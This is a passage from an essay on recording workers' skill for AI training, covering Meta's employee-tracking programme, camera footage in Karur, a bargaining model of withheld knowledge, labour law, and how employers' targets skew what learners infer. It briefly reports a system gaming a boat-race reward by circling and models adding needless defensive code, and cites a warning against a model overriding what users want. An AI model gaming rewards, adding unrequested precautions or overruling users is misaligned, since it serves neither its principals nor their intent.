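Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open data the programme had collected. The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta paused the programme on 22 June and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. According to the latest reports, from mid-September, there were over 1,800 signatures and the programme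 was still suspended. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It has not explained how it used the recordings it already had, or whether it trained any model on them.

Employees who disabled the software were withholding what they knew, much as the operators in Roy's machine shop hid their real pace from the time-study men. But Roy's operators also changed how they worked, whereas the reports from Meta only describe people avoiding the recording. The employees' motives were also mixed, since someone who fears for her credit card number would object to the software even if no machine were learning from her. So Meta's experience supports only the part of the historical prediction that says some workers will try to withhold a recording when they know what it is for. We don't know whether the others worked differently while the software was running.

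The extent of the opposition is also unclear. The signatures amount to only 2% or 3% of Meta's worldwide staff, but Meta was recording only its US employees, and signing must have felt risky during layoffs. The petition led to a 30-minute pause, but Meta stopped the programme only after a security failure.

The June concessions would also have changed what a model could learn. If people paused the software while handling sensitive material, and those who handled it all day were exempt, the remaining recordings would contain few examples of anyone handling a confidential file carefully. The Oregon admissions committee's data had a similar gap, because the applicants it rejected were not a random sample either.

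### Filming in Karur

Kirubakaran, the apron packer in Karur, did not know that her recording was meant to train a robot to do her job until NPR's reporter told her. Before then she could have objected to the camera, but not to that use of the recording. Even after she knew, refusing could have been risky, because her pay is low and she knows no other job.

She would also have had trouble finding the right person to complain to. Meta's employees worked for the company that recorded them and wanted the data, so they knew where to send a petition. In Karur, the factory employs the packers, Objectways collects the footage, and AI developers buy it. If the packers persuaded their factory to stop the recording, a developer could buy footage of packing at another factory. The factory also couldn't guarantee what a developer would do with footage the developer had already bought.

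### An experiment with people who sell survey answers

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) test whether people become less willing to hand over data when they know it can train AI. For the March 2026 version, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises, they recruited 971 people through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Danielle Li, one of the three economists, also worked on the study of customer-support agents and their AI assistant.

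Half of the participants, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that didn't mention this. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. With about 485 people in each group, this 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Those who had seen the explanation were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

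An earlier draft, from September 2025, reported a much smaller effect. When the researchers asked 1,039 people for permission to use that day's answers to train AI, the great majority in both groups agreed, and the video reduced agreement by about 3%. That video described recordings of office work and customer service, while the later one mentioned the participants' own survey answers. People may care more when the example is about them, but the researchers also asked for different data in the two versions, so comparing them can't show whether the example caused the difference.

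In some ways, people who sell survey answers are good stand-ins for employees. They earn part of their income this way, companies are building AI systems to answer surveys in their place, and those who refused the offer gave up $10. But they risked nothing else. An employee who refuses may annoy a manager or lose a job, and Meta at first did not allow employees to refuse. Answering surveys also takes less tacit skill than calming an angry customer. And because the survey data already existed, the $10 offer could not show whether people would work differently to hide what they know.

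The 2025 draft also asked participants about their main jobs. Those who had seen the AI-training video scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer, for example by documenting their work or giving a recorded demonstration. They were also somewhat more likely to say that they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems if their employer watched them, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All these answers are about what people expect to do. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) gets closer to the real decision by having knowledge workers review material derived from their own work and choose what an AI system may reuse.

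### Why holding back can be rational

Cullen and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain why workers might withhold knowledge. It has one firm, several workers and two periods:

1. The firm and each worker agree on a wage for the first period. The wage can't depend on how much the worker reveals, because the firm doesn't yet know what she knows.
2. She decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. Hiding some of it takes effort and lowers her output.
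3. The firm trains an AI system on the records.
4. The firm and the worker bargain again over the second period's wage. If they fail to agree, the firm can still use the AI.

Take an invented example. A clerk produces work worth 100 in each period, and she and the firm split the gain from reaching an agreement equally. Without AI, the firm gets nothing if they fail to agree, so the gain is 100 and her wage is 50. Now suppose that an AI trained on her work could produce 40 without her. The gain from hiring her falls to 60, and her wage in the second period is

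0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30

If she hid enough to halve what the AI could produce, her wage would be 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40. Hiding is worth it if the extra 10 outweighs the effort. In this example, the AI hasn't replaced her, and the firm still produces 100 in the second period. Her wage falls only because the firm could manage more easily without her.

If hiding takes no effort, everyone may end up worse off. Workers hide everything, so the firm loses their first-period output and the AI learns nothing. In that case even the firm would gain from a binding promise not to train on the records, but such promises aren't possible in the model. Merrick's rifle worker received a written guarantee of this kind.

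The model also helps explain why the machinists at Midvale drove out anyone who wouldn't keep to the agreed pace. In the model, workers' records overlap, so once your colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs, hiding your own knowledge does little to protect your wage. A few people who share everything can therefore leave the others with little reason to hold back.

### Comparing a ban with individual and collective ownership

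The researchers also asked the 2025 survey participants who saw the AI-training video about three possible rules. About two-thirds liked letting each worker own their work data and decide whether to sell it for AI training. Just under half liked collective ownership by everyone in the same role, and a similar share liked a ban on using work data to develop AI. The researchers argue that individual ownership, the most popular rule, may leave workers worse off than the ban.

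Suppose a firm could build a system worth 10 from the records of either of two clerks, Asha or Ben. If Ben has already sold his records, Asha's add nothing, so the firm has no reason to pay for them. The same is true of Ben's if Asha has sold hers. If each bargains alone and assumes the other will sell, they earn nothing from the records and the firm keeps the whole 10. If they bargain together, they can threaten to withhold both sets of records, which would leave the firm with nothing. Splitting the 10 evenly with the firm would then give the clerks 5 between them.

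The same thing can happen to wages. The table shows each worker's second-period wage if nobody has hidden anything. It continues the example of the clerk who produces 100, but now she has several equally skilled colleagues whose records are interchangeable with hers.

| Rule | AI can produce 40 per job | AI can produce 120 per job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on recording for AI | 50 | 50 |
| Employer owns the records | 30 | 0 |
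| Each worker owns their own records | 30 | 0 |
| Workers own the records collectively | 50 | 60 |

Individual ownership removes a worker's reason to hide what she knows, because hiding it could only lower the value of the records she has to sell. But her wage still falls, because the firm can train the AI on her colleagues' records if she refuses to sell. A ban protects wages but gives up the extra output when the AI can produce 120. (Congress chose a ban after the Watertown strike, but it covered only the use of stopwatches on government work.) With collective ownership, the firm has neither workers nor AI if talks fail, so the workers get half of whatever they and the AI can produce.

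In this model, a union that bargained over wages without controlling the records would still get only 30 for each member if the AI could produce 40 per job without anyone's permission.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) also argues for collective bargaining, on the ground that cheap copying pushes the price of information towards zero. The Prolific experiment provides a little evidence that competition weakens sellers. The researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey to help build an AI model of them. Those who had seen the AI-training video asked for about $13 more than those who hadn't, but only $4 more when both groups were reminded that the researchers could use somebody else's data. These estimates are too noisy to rely on much.

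The case for collective ownership depends heavily on the assumption that workers' records overlap. If the firm needed both Asha's records and Ben's, either worker could block the whole 10 alone, so individual owners would have a strong bargaining position. Robots seem to learn more from varied recordings than from similar ones, so a worker with an unusual skill may be able to charge for recordings of it. Packers whose footage resembles that of thousands of others probably can't.

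Another assumption of the model is that the firm has no other source of training data. A union at one factory in Karur could not stop a developer from buying footage elsewhere, so workers might have to bargain as a whole occupation, perhaps across several countries. Some AI systems also learn largely from graded practice, as DeepSeek's did in mathematics. Withholding recordings would do little to stop these systems, just as machinists could not have stopped Taylor's metal-cutting experiments by keeping what they knew to themselves.

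Cullen and colleagues say their model leaves out conflict within the union, which could be serious. At the American software company, the best support agents' chats helped train an assistant that mainly benefited the least skilled. The top agents might reasonably want more than an equal share of any payment, and the others might vote against giving it to them. The model also leaves out other employers, whose better offers could protect workers' wages.

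### What the law allows

US employers have wide freedom to record workers, and neither federal labour law nor California's privacy law gives workers a general right to refuse recording for AI training. Federal labour law does restrict spying on workers who are organising, and since 2023 California's law has let employees of larger companies see and, with exceptions, delete personal data about them. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, therefore slightly overstated employers' freedom when she told Reuters that federally "there is no limit on worker surveillance" and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it.

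American copyright law also favours employers. Under the "work for hire" rule, an employer owns what its employees create as part of their jobs. Cullen and colleagues point out that lawmakers designed the rule for products such as reports and designs, not for a log of how somebody moved a mouse. But a worker who can show that the rule doesn't cover the log would not automatically own it. For now, contracts may offer the best protection. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract that stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

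European law is much stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and generally doesn't let a company reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. An employee's consent is a weak basis because the employer has so much power over them. Consent to Meta's programme would have been especially weak, because it was required and employees couldn't opt out. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, told Reuters that Meta's monitoring would probably violate the GDPR. Italy explicitly forbids electronic monitoring to track productivity, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

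Meta did not install the software on its European employees' computers. Platformer attributes this to European privacy laws and worker protections, which apparently prevented the kind of recording that the American petition did not stop. But The Next Web has reported that the programme collected substantially more data about European employees than Meta acknowledged. This could happen, for example, when a screenshot of an American employee's chat includes a European colleague's messages.

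India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and Kirubakaran could not have given informed consent to a purpose she didn't know. However, the Act lets employers use personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment", though it seems a stretch to apply this to selling footage so that another company can train robots. It is also arguable whether a film of somebody's hands identifies her. In any case, the government's November 2025 rules postponed the Act's main duties for 18 months. Indian copyright law treats a film's producer as its author, meaning whoever took the initiative and responsibility for making it, which is unlikely to be the packer who wore the camera.

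### The employer's claim and the worker's

Employers can argue that they have already paid for the work. They also supplied the equipment, the customers and often the training behind the worker's skill. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that workers develop their judgement through colleagues, clients and the organisation's resources, so no simple claim of individual ownership holds. A recording may also contain a customer's secrets or a colleague's ideas, which the worker has no right to sell. The problem already arises with contractors. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements* mentions a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload samples of real work, some of which could belong to the contractors' clients or former employers.

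In the 2025 survey, half of the workers who had not seen the AI-training video agreed that an employer should have the right even to recordings of how they do their jobs, and 14% disagreed. But watching the video nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from about 6% to 11%.

The workers' best argument is that their wages paid for their work, not for a copy of their skill that the employer can use after they leave. Most of them agreed to those wages before anyone thought of training AI on the recordings. They may also have learned much of the skill in earlier jobs, at other employers' expense or their own. An employer could reply that future wages will rise to reflect the value of the recordings. In the model, this can happen for a worker whose knowledge is crucial to the AI, but not for workers whose recordings are interchangeable.

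Rights over the recordings could be divided between employers and workers. An employer could keep customer information and use recordings to train new staff, but need the workers' agreement to train an AI on the recordings or sell them to another company. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* suggests keeping a worker's recorded expertise in a store that the worker controls or governs jointly with the employer. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, include intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions. Irish broadcaster RTÉ's analysis of Meta's programme argues that workers can also push back by coordinating their use of existing rights.

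Workers have the most power to negotiate an agreement before a developer trains a model on their recordings, so they need to know what the camera is for before they put it on. An employer can delete a video if a worker withdraws permission, but training spreads her contribution across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It is then very hard to identify which part came from her, either to remove it or to pay her for it.

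## Whose purposes a recording of work encodes

A union that owned its members' recordings could decide who trained on them, but the recordings would still show people doing what an employer had told them to do. A machine trained on those recordings would learn some of the members' purposes and some of the employer's, with no labels to distinguish them.

Naveen Kumar, an engineering graduate at Objectways in Karur, folds hand towels with a camera on his forehead. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes one day's instructions. Kumar had to take each towel from a basket on his right using only his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of his desk. If he missed a step or took more than a minute, he had to start again. An analyst who looked for what stays constant across many repetitions, as Bernstein's later work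 suggests, would find that the towel always ends up in the left corner, even though Kumar presumably doesn't care which corner it is.

### The task and its targets

Clients influence a recording first by choosing the task. Objectways' clients ask for videos of people folding clothes, making coffee and making sandwiches, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Dev Mandal, who started a similar business in Bengaluru, gave it up partly because clients specified everything down to the exact colour of the table.

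This does little harm when the client knows what it asked for. It matters more when the learner doesn't know that a target shaped the behaviour. Speed targets are probably common, since 72% of American firms in an OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues said they monitor how fast people work.

In an invented example, a call-centre agent has a caller whose problem is hard to solve. She can solve it, or she can end the call early by telling the caller to restart the machine and ring back if that doesn't help. Solving it is worth 3 to her, but she misses the call centre's time target and loses 2 through a lost bonus and trouble with her supervisor, leaving 1. Ending the call early is worth 1.5.

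In the noisy-choice model from the section on inferring goals, with β = 1, the chance that she cuts the call short is

exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(1)) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 2.72) ≈ 62%

A learner that knows nothing about the target works backwards from the 62%. It calculates ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5 and infers that cutting a call short is better than finishing it by 0.5. But the agent herself thinks finishing is better by 1.5, and without the target she would finish

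exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1.5)) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 4.48) ≈ 82%

of these calls. The learner has got the size of her preference wrong and also its direction.

The machine could easily treat callers worse than she does. A program that maximises the inferred reward takes the better-scoring action every time, so it would cut short all of these calls, including the 38% that she finishes despite the penalty. Removing a pilot's less frequent actions mostly removed mistakes from the autopilots, but here it would remove the calls in which she did what she thought was right.

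### What people believe the camera is for

HR staff at a garment factory on the outskirts of Delhi told tailors that the small cameras on their heads would let prospective clients see the quality of their work, and that this would bring more orders and pay rises. The tailors suspected that the real reason was AI, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). One of them, Ankush Yadav, and his friends pried the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips that had captured their hands and everything they said.

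If a tailor believed the HR staff, he thought customers were watching and had a reason to sew more neatly than usual, and perhaps more slowly. If he suspected the footage was for AI, he had a reason to show as little as possible. A learner with only the footage could mistake either kind of altered sewing for the factory's ordinary standard. Frank Gilbreth's bricklayers also used one method when teaching and another when working, but they knew whom they were teaching. In Delhi, the factory's management decided what to tell the tailors about who would watch.

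### Which people and which clips

Cullen and colleagues report that AI firms building customer-service systems often ask a company for recordings of its top performers. Somebody in management has to decide who those are.

Suppose the invented agent has a colleague who values calls exactly as she does but is about to retire, so missing the time target has no consequences for her. The colleague finishes 82% of her difficult calls. If managers rank agents by how often they meet the target, the developer gets the first agent's calls and infers that cutting calls short is better. If managers rank agents by how many problems they solve, the developer gets the colleague's calls and infers the opposite, even though both agents value calls the same way.

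Someone may then delete some of the recordings. Kumar told Christopher that his team sometimes has to delete nearly 150 or 200 videos because of "silly errors" in how they folded or placed things. If reviewers in the call centre deleted half of the first agent's finished calls because they ran over time, 622 short calls and 189 finished ones would remain from the original 1,000. With β = 1, the inferred difference in favour of short calls would then be ln(622 / 189) ≈ 1.2. At that β, deleting half the examples of one action always moves the inferred difference against that action by ln 2, or about 0.7, whatever the demonstrator wanted.

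| Calls the learner sees | Share finished | Inferred advantage of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first agent's | 38% | −0.5 |
| The first agent's, after reviewers delete half of the finished ones | 23% | −1.2 |
| Equal numbers from her and her colleague | 60% | +0.4 |
| The colleague's | 82% | +1.5 |

Deleting clips is often sensible. Objectways' client wanted neatly folded towels, so removing clips of clumsy folding makes the videos better evidence of what the client wants, though worse evidence of how people fold towels. Because Kumar starts again whenever he misses a step, a robot can't learn from his finished videos how to carry on after missing one. Keeping the failed attempts and labeling them as such would avoid this, and Christopher reports that some robotics developers train on both failed and successful attempts.

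### Labels and the training objective

Kumar and his colleagues also annotate the videos. They draw boxes around parts of the picture, tag the towels, note whether an arm moved left or right, and classify each gesture. People's purposes can affect these labels only a little, much less than they can affect labels that grade the work.

In *Aligned to whom?*, the software engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) complains that AI models write code full of needless precautions against errors, and blames non-experts who rewarded this habit during training. This is an opinion, not an experimental finding, and the models might also have learned the habit from the code they were trained on. But the explanation is plausible, because a grader who can't tell careful code from code that only looks careful will reward both.

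A call centre can make the same kind of mistake without any human graders. If it labels a problem "solved" whenever the caller doesn't ring back within a week, a caller who gave up and bought another company's product counts as a success.

Finally, the developer decides what the model should maximise. It could use the same transcripts to train a model to imitate the top agents' words, earn high customer ratings or keep calls short. A model trained to keep calls short would reflect the time target even if every recorded agent had ignored it. The developer of the assistant for support agents in the Philippines deliberately favoured empathetic replies, so customers may have been getting the developer's idea of good service as well as the best agents' skill.

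### When the target is part of the job

The learner in the call-centre example did not necessarily make an error. The agent's employer pays her to run a service and may legitimately decide what the service is for. A time target can also protect other customers. Suppose that finishing a difficult call takes six extra minutes, and that the wait harms the people in the queue by a total of 2 on the same scale. Counting everybody, cutting the call short is then better by 0.5, so the learner reached the right answer even though it had no information about the queue.

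The demonstrator's own purposes aren't automatically better than her employer's, either. The agent may put a value of 1.5 on cutting a call short partly because she would like a break, and nobody would want a machine to learn that motive.

But the learner's answer, to keep calls short, is right only while people are waiting. There may be no queue at three in the morning, and software that can talk to many callers at once may never have one. The machine would then keep cutting calls short even though nobody was waiting. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children had the same weakness, because nobody could make the right exceptions without knowing that the drug stains developing teeth.

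A fair test for error is whether the commissioner would want the machine to stop if they saw what it does and why. Managers who chose a time target as a rough measure of efficiency might be dismayed to find callers ringing three times about one fault. But some harmful behaviour is not an error by this test. A company that makes subscriptions hard to cancel might be delighted with a system that hangs up on people who try. The system would have learned the company's purpose correctly, so the objection would be to that purpose.

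### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a version of this problem for decades, because employers can't write down everything they want from employees. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the worker gets for every action in every possible circumstance, which no real contract does. Even a seemingly complete agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

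Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court can't enforce a term about something that nobody can observe or prove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same causes behind faulty reward functions, and conclude that such failures are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to collect points by going in circles without finishing the race. The call centre's bonus is a contract with a similar gap, since managers can measure minutes much more easily than they can find out whether a machine still works the next day.

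Some gaps in a contract are deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a court fill the gap. One party may also keep quiet about a missing term because raising it would give away something valuable, as the operators in Roy's machine shop kept quiet about jobs that were too easy for the price.

The comparison is imperfect because an employee has her own aims, while a machine in principle has only the aim its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that once the stated reward differs from what people want, the machine and the people are working against each other anyway. Learning from recordings makes this worse in one respect, because a system trained on the agent's calls can inherit the gaps in her contract in addition to those in its own reward function.

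Incomplete contracts work tolerably well between people because culture and law supply the missing terms. A pea supplier knows that the peas have to be edible even if the contract doesn't say so. The 38% of difficult calls that the agent finishes at her own expense could be evidence of such a term. She may understand her job to include not leaving somebody with a broken machine, whatever the bonus scheme rewards. The noisy-choice model can't express this because it treats finishing as the worse option, chosen less often. A program that then maximises the inferred reward discards the unwritten term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build systems that can fill gaps as people do, which would require treating an employee's departures from her incentives as information.

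### The standards of a role

If the agent's preferences and her employer's targets are both unreliable guides, a machine might aim at what a good support agent would do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards.

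They argue against using preferences as the target partly because preferences change and are often incomplete, and partly because some are unacceptable. Preferences also come from values and reasons, which are more fundamental. The same person wants different things as a parent and as an employee. The call-centre agent may find slow callers irritating, but she would agree that a good agent is patient with them.

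This approach also gives employers reasonable freedom to define the role. The role can include keeping calls brief when others are waiting, but not telling callers that a fault is fixed when it isn't, whatever the target.

The paper accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks, where a formula can sum up what matters. Towel folding looks like one such task. A general assistant is harder, and giving it a separate reward for each kind of task doesn't solve the problem, because it would then have an incentive to steer people towards the tasks with the highest rewards. A support system that scored more for password resets than for billing disputes might encourage callers to describe a billing dispute as a password problem.

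Recordings can help identify a role's standards, especially if agents at companies with very different targets all refuse to do the same profitable thing. But a shared bad habit can look like a standard. If most chick sexers hid their mistakes by calling doubtful birds male, an analyst might take that for the norm of the trade. Current practice is also far from meeting the demand for negotiation. Nobody asked Shoba Kirubakaran what a good apron packer does. The weapons factory in Kongsberg, where the union had a say in how the computers were used, comes closest in this history.

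### Purposes set in writing

Developers can also write down what they want, much as numerical control started from a drawing instead of a machinist's movements. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Under the Spec, instructions are still usually the clearest signal of what people value.

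The Model Spec is also fairly clear about whose purposes count. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products direct the model within them, and users direct its work within both. In the call centre, the company would be the developer and the caller the user. The company could write "keep calls under eight minutes when people are waiting". From this instruction, the learner could tell that the limit is a target, who set it and when it applies, none of which it could learn from the agent's calls. Anyone who dislikes the target can also find the instruction and object to it.

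*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that predicts a user would regret sending an angry email can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. On this view, a model that infers a reward function from someone's past behaviour should generally use it to ask her questions rather than to overrule her.

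Writing purposes down is also a form of codification and has the familiar weaknesses. The Spec tells the model to follow relevant social norms, but someone or something still has to recognise which norms are relevant, as Ryle's chess player had to see which maxim fitted the position. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, ordinary applications couldn't show which weights Dawes's admissions committee was using.

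Training a model to follow such a document is also difficult. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic, which trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, makes a similar admission. There is little independent guidance on how to write these documents, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) lists eight open problems.

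Instructions can be misleading as well as incomplete. A manager may write "solve every caller's problem" while paying a bonus for short calls. A model with only the instruction or only the recordings would miss the conflict, but someone who had both could see it and ask the manager which goal she meant. Recordings can also show things nobody thought to write down, such as how long a good agent lets an upset caller talk before turning to the problem.

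### Recording the conditions as well as the work

The easiest remedy is to store the incentives with the behaviour. For each call, the developer would need the time target, the bonus, the length of the queue and what the agent had been told about the recording. The developer would also need to know how the company chose the agents, how many calls it deleted and why it deleted them. If the stored data included the penalty of 2 that the target imposed on the agent, a learner could add this back to its estimate and get −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which is how much more the agent thinks finishing is worth than cutting the call short.

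But the bonus scheme determines only how much money an agent loses by missing a target. Missing it might matter a great deal to an agent on probation and not at all to her retiring colleague. Yuan argues more generally that experts under the same constraints can reach different judgements because they interpret those constraints according to different commitments, such as efficiency or craftsmanship.

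A call centre could measure how much its target discourages the agent from finishing difficult calls by suspending the target on some shifts. She would go from finishing 38% of these calls to finishing 82%, and the inferred advantage of finishing would rise from −0.5 to 1.5. The difference of 2 is how much the target counts against finishing for her, and the learner could infer it without being told. Rawat and Rust note that with enough past variation of this kind, an analyst can make some predictions about new policies without inferring anybody's preferences.

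The calls on different shifts would have to be similar, and the agents would have to believe that the target had really been suspended. Roy's machinists wouldn't have believed it, and an agent might also suspect that her supervisor was still timing her calls.

Asking people for their reasons is more direct. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, warns that experts give a "lossy reconstruction" of their judgement, as the surgeons did when they left out most of their decisions while teaching. The agent may also not want to tell her employer that she rushed a caller to earn a bonus. She would probably give more useful answers if someone other than her supervisor asked her about a particular call soon afterwards, including whether she would have handled it the same way without a target.

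She could also correct the result. If the developer showed her how the system handled new calls, she would quickly notice that it hung up on people she would have liked to help. McDermott's experts supplied many of XCON's missing rules this way. It also fits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea of planned renegotiation, in which people leave a gap because they expect to fill it when they know more. This works only if her corrections reach the system, and if they have to go through the manager who set the time target, he may well restore it. Callers also need a way to correct the system, since they are the ones who find out the next morning whether their machine still works.
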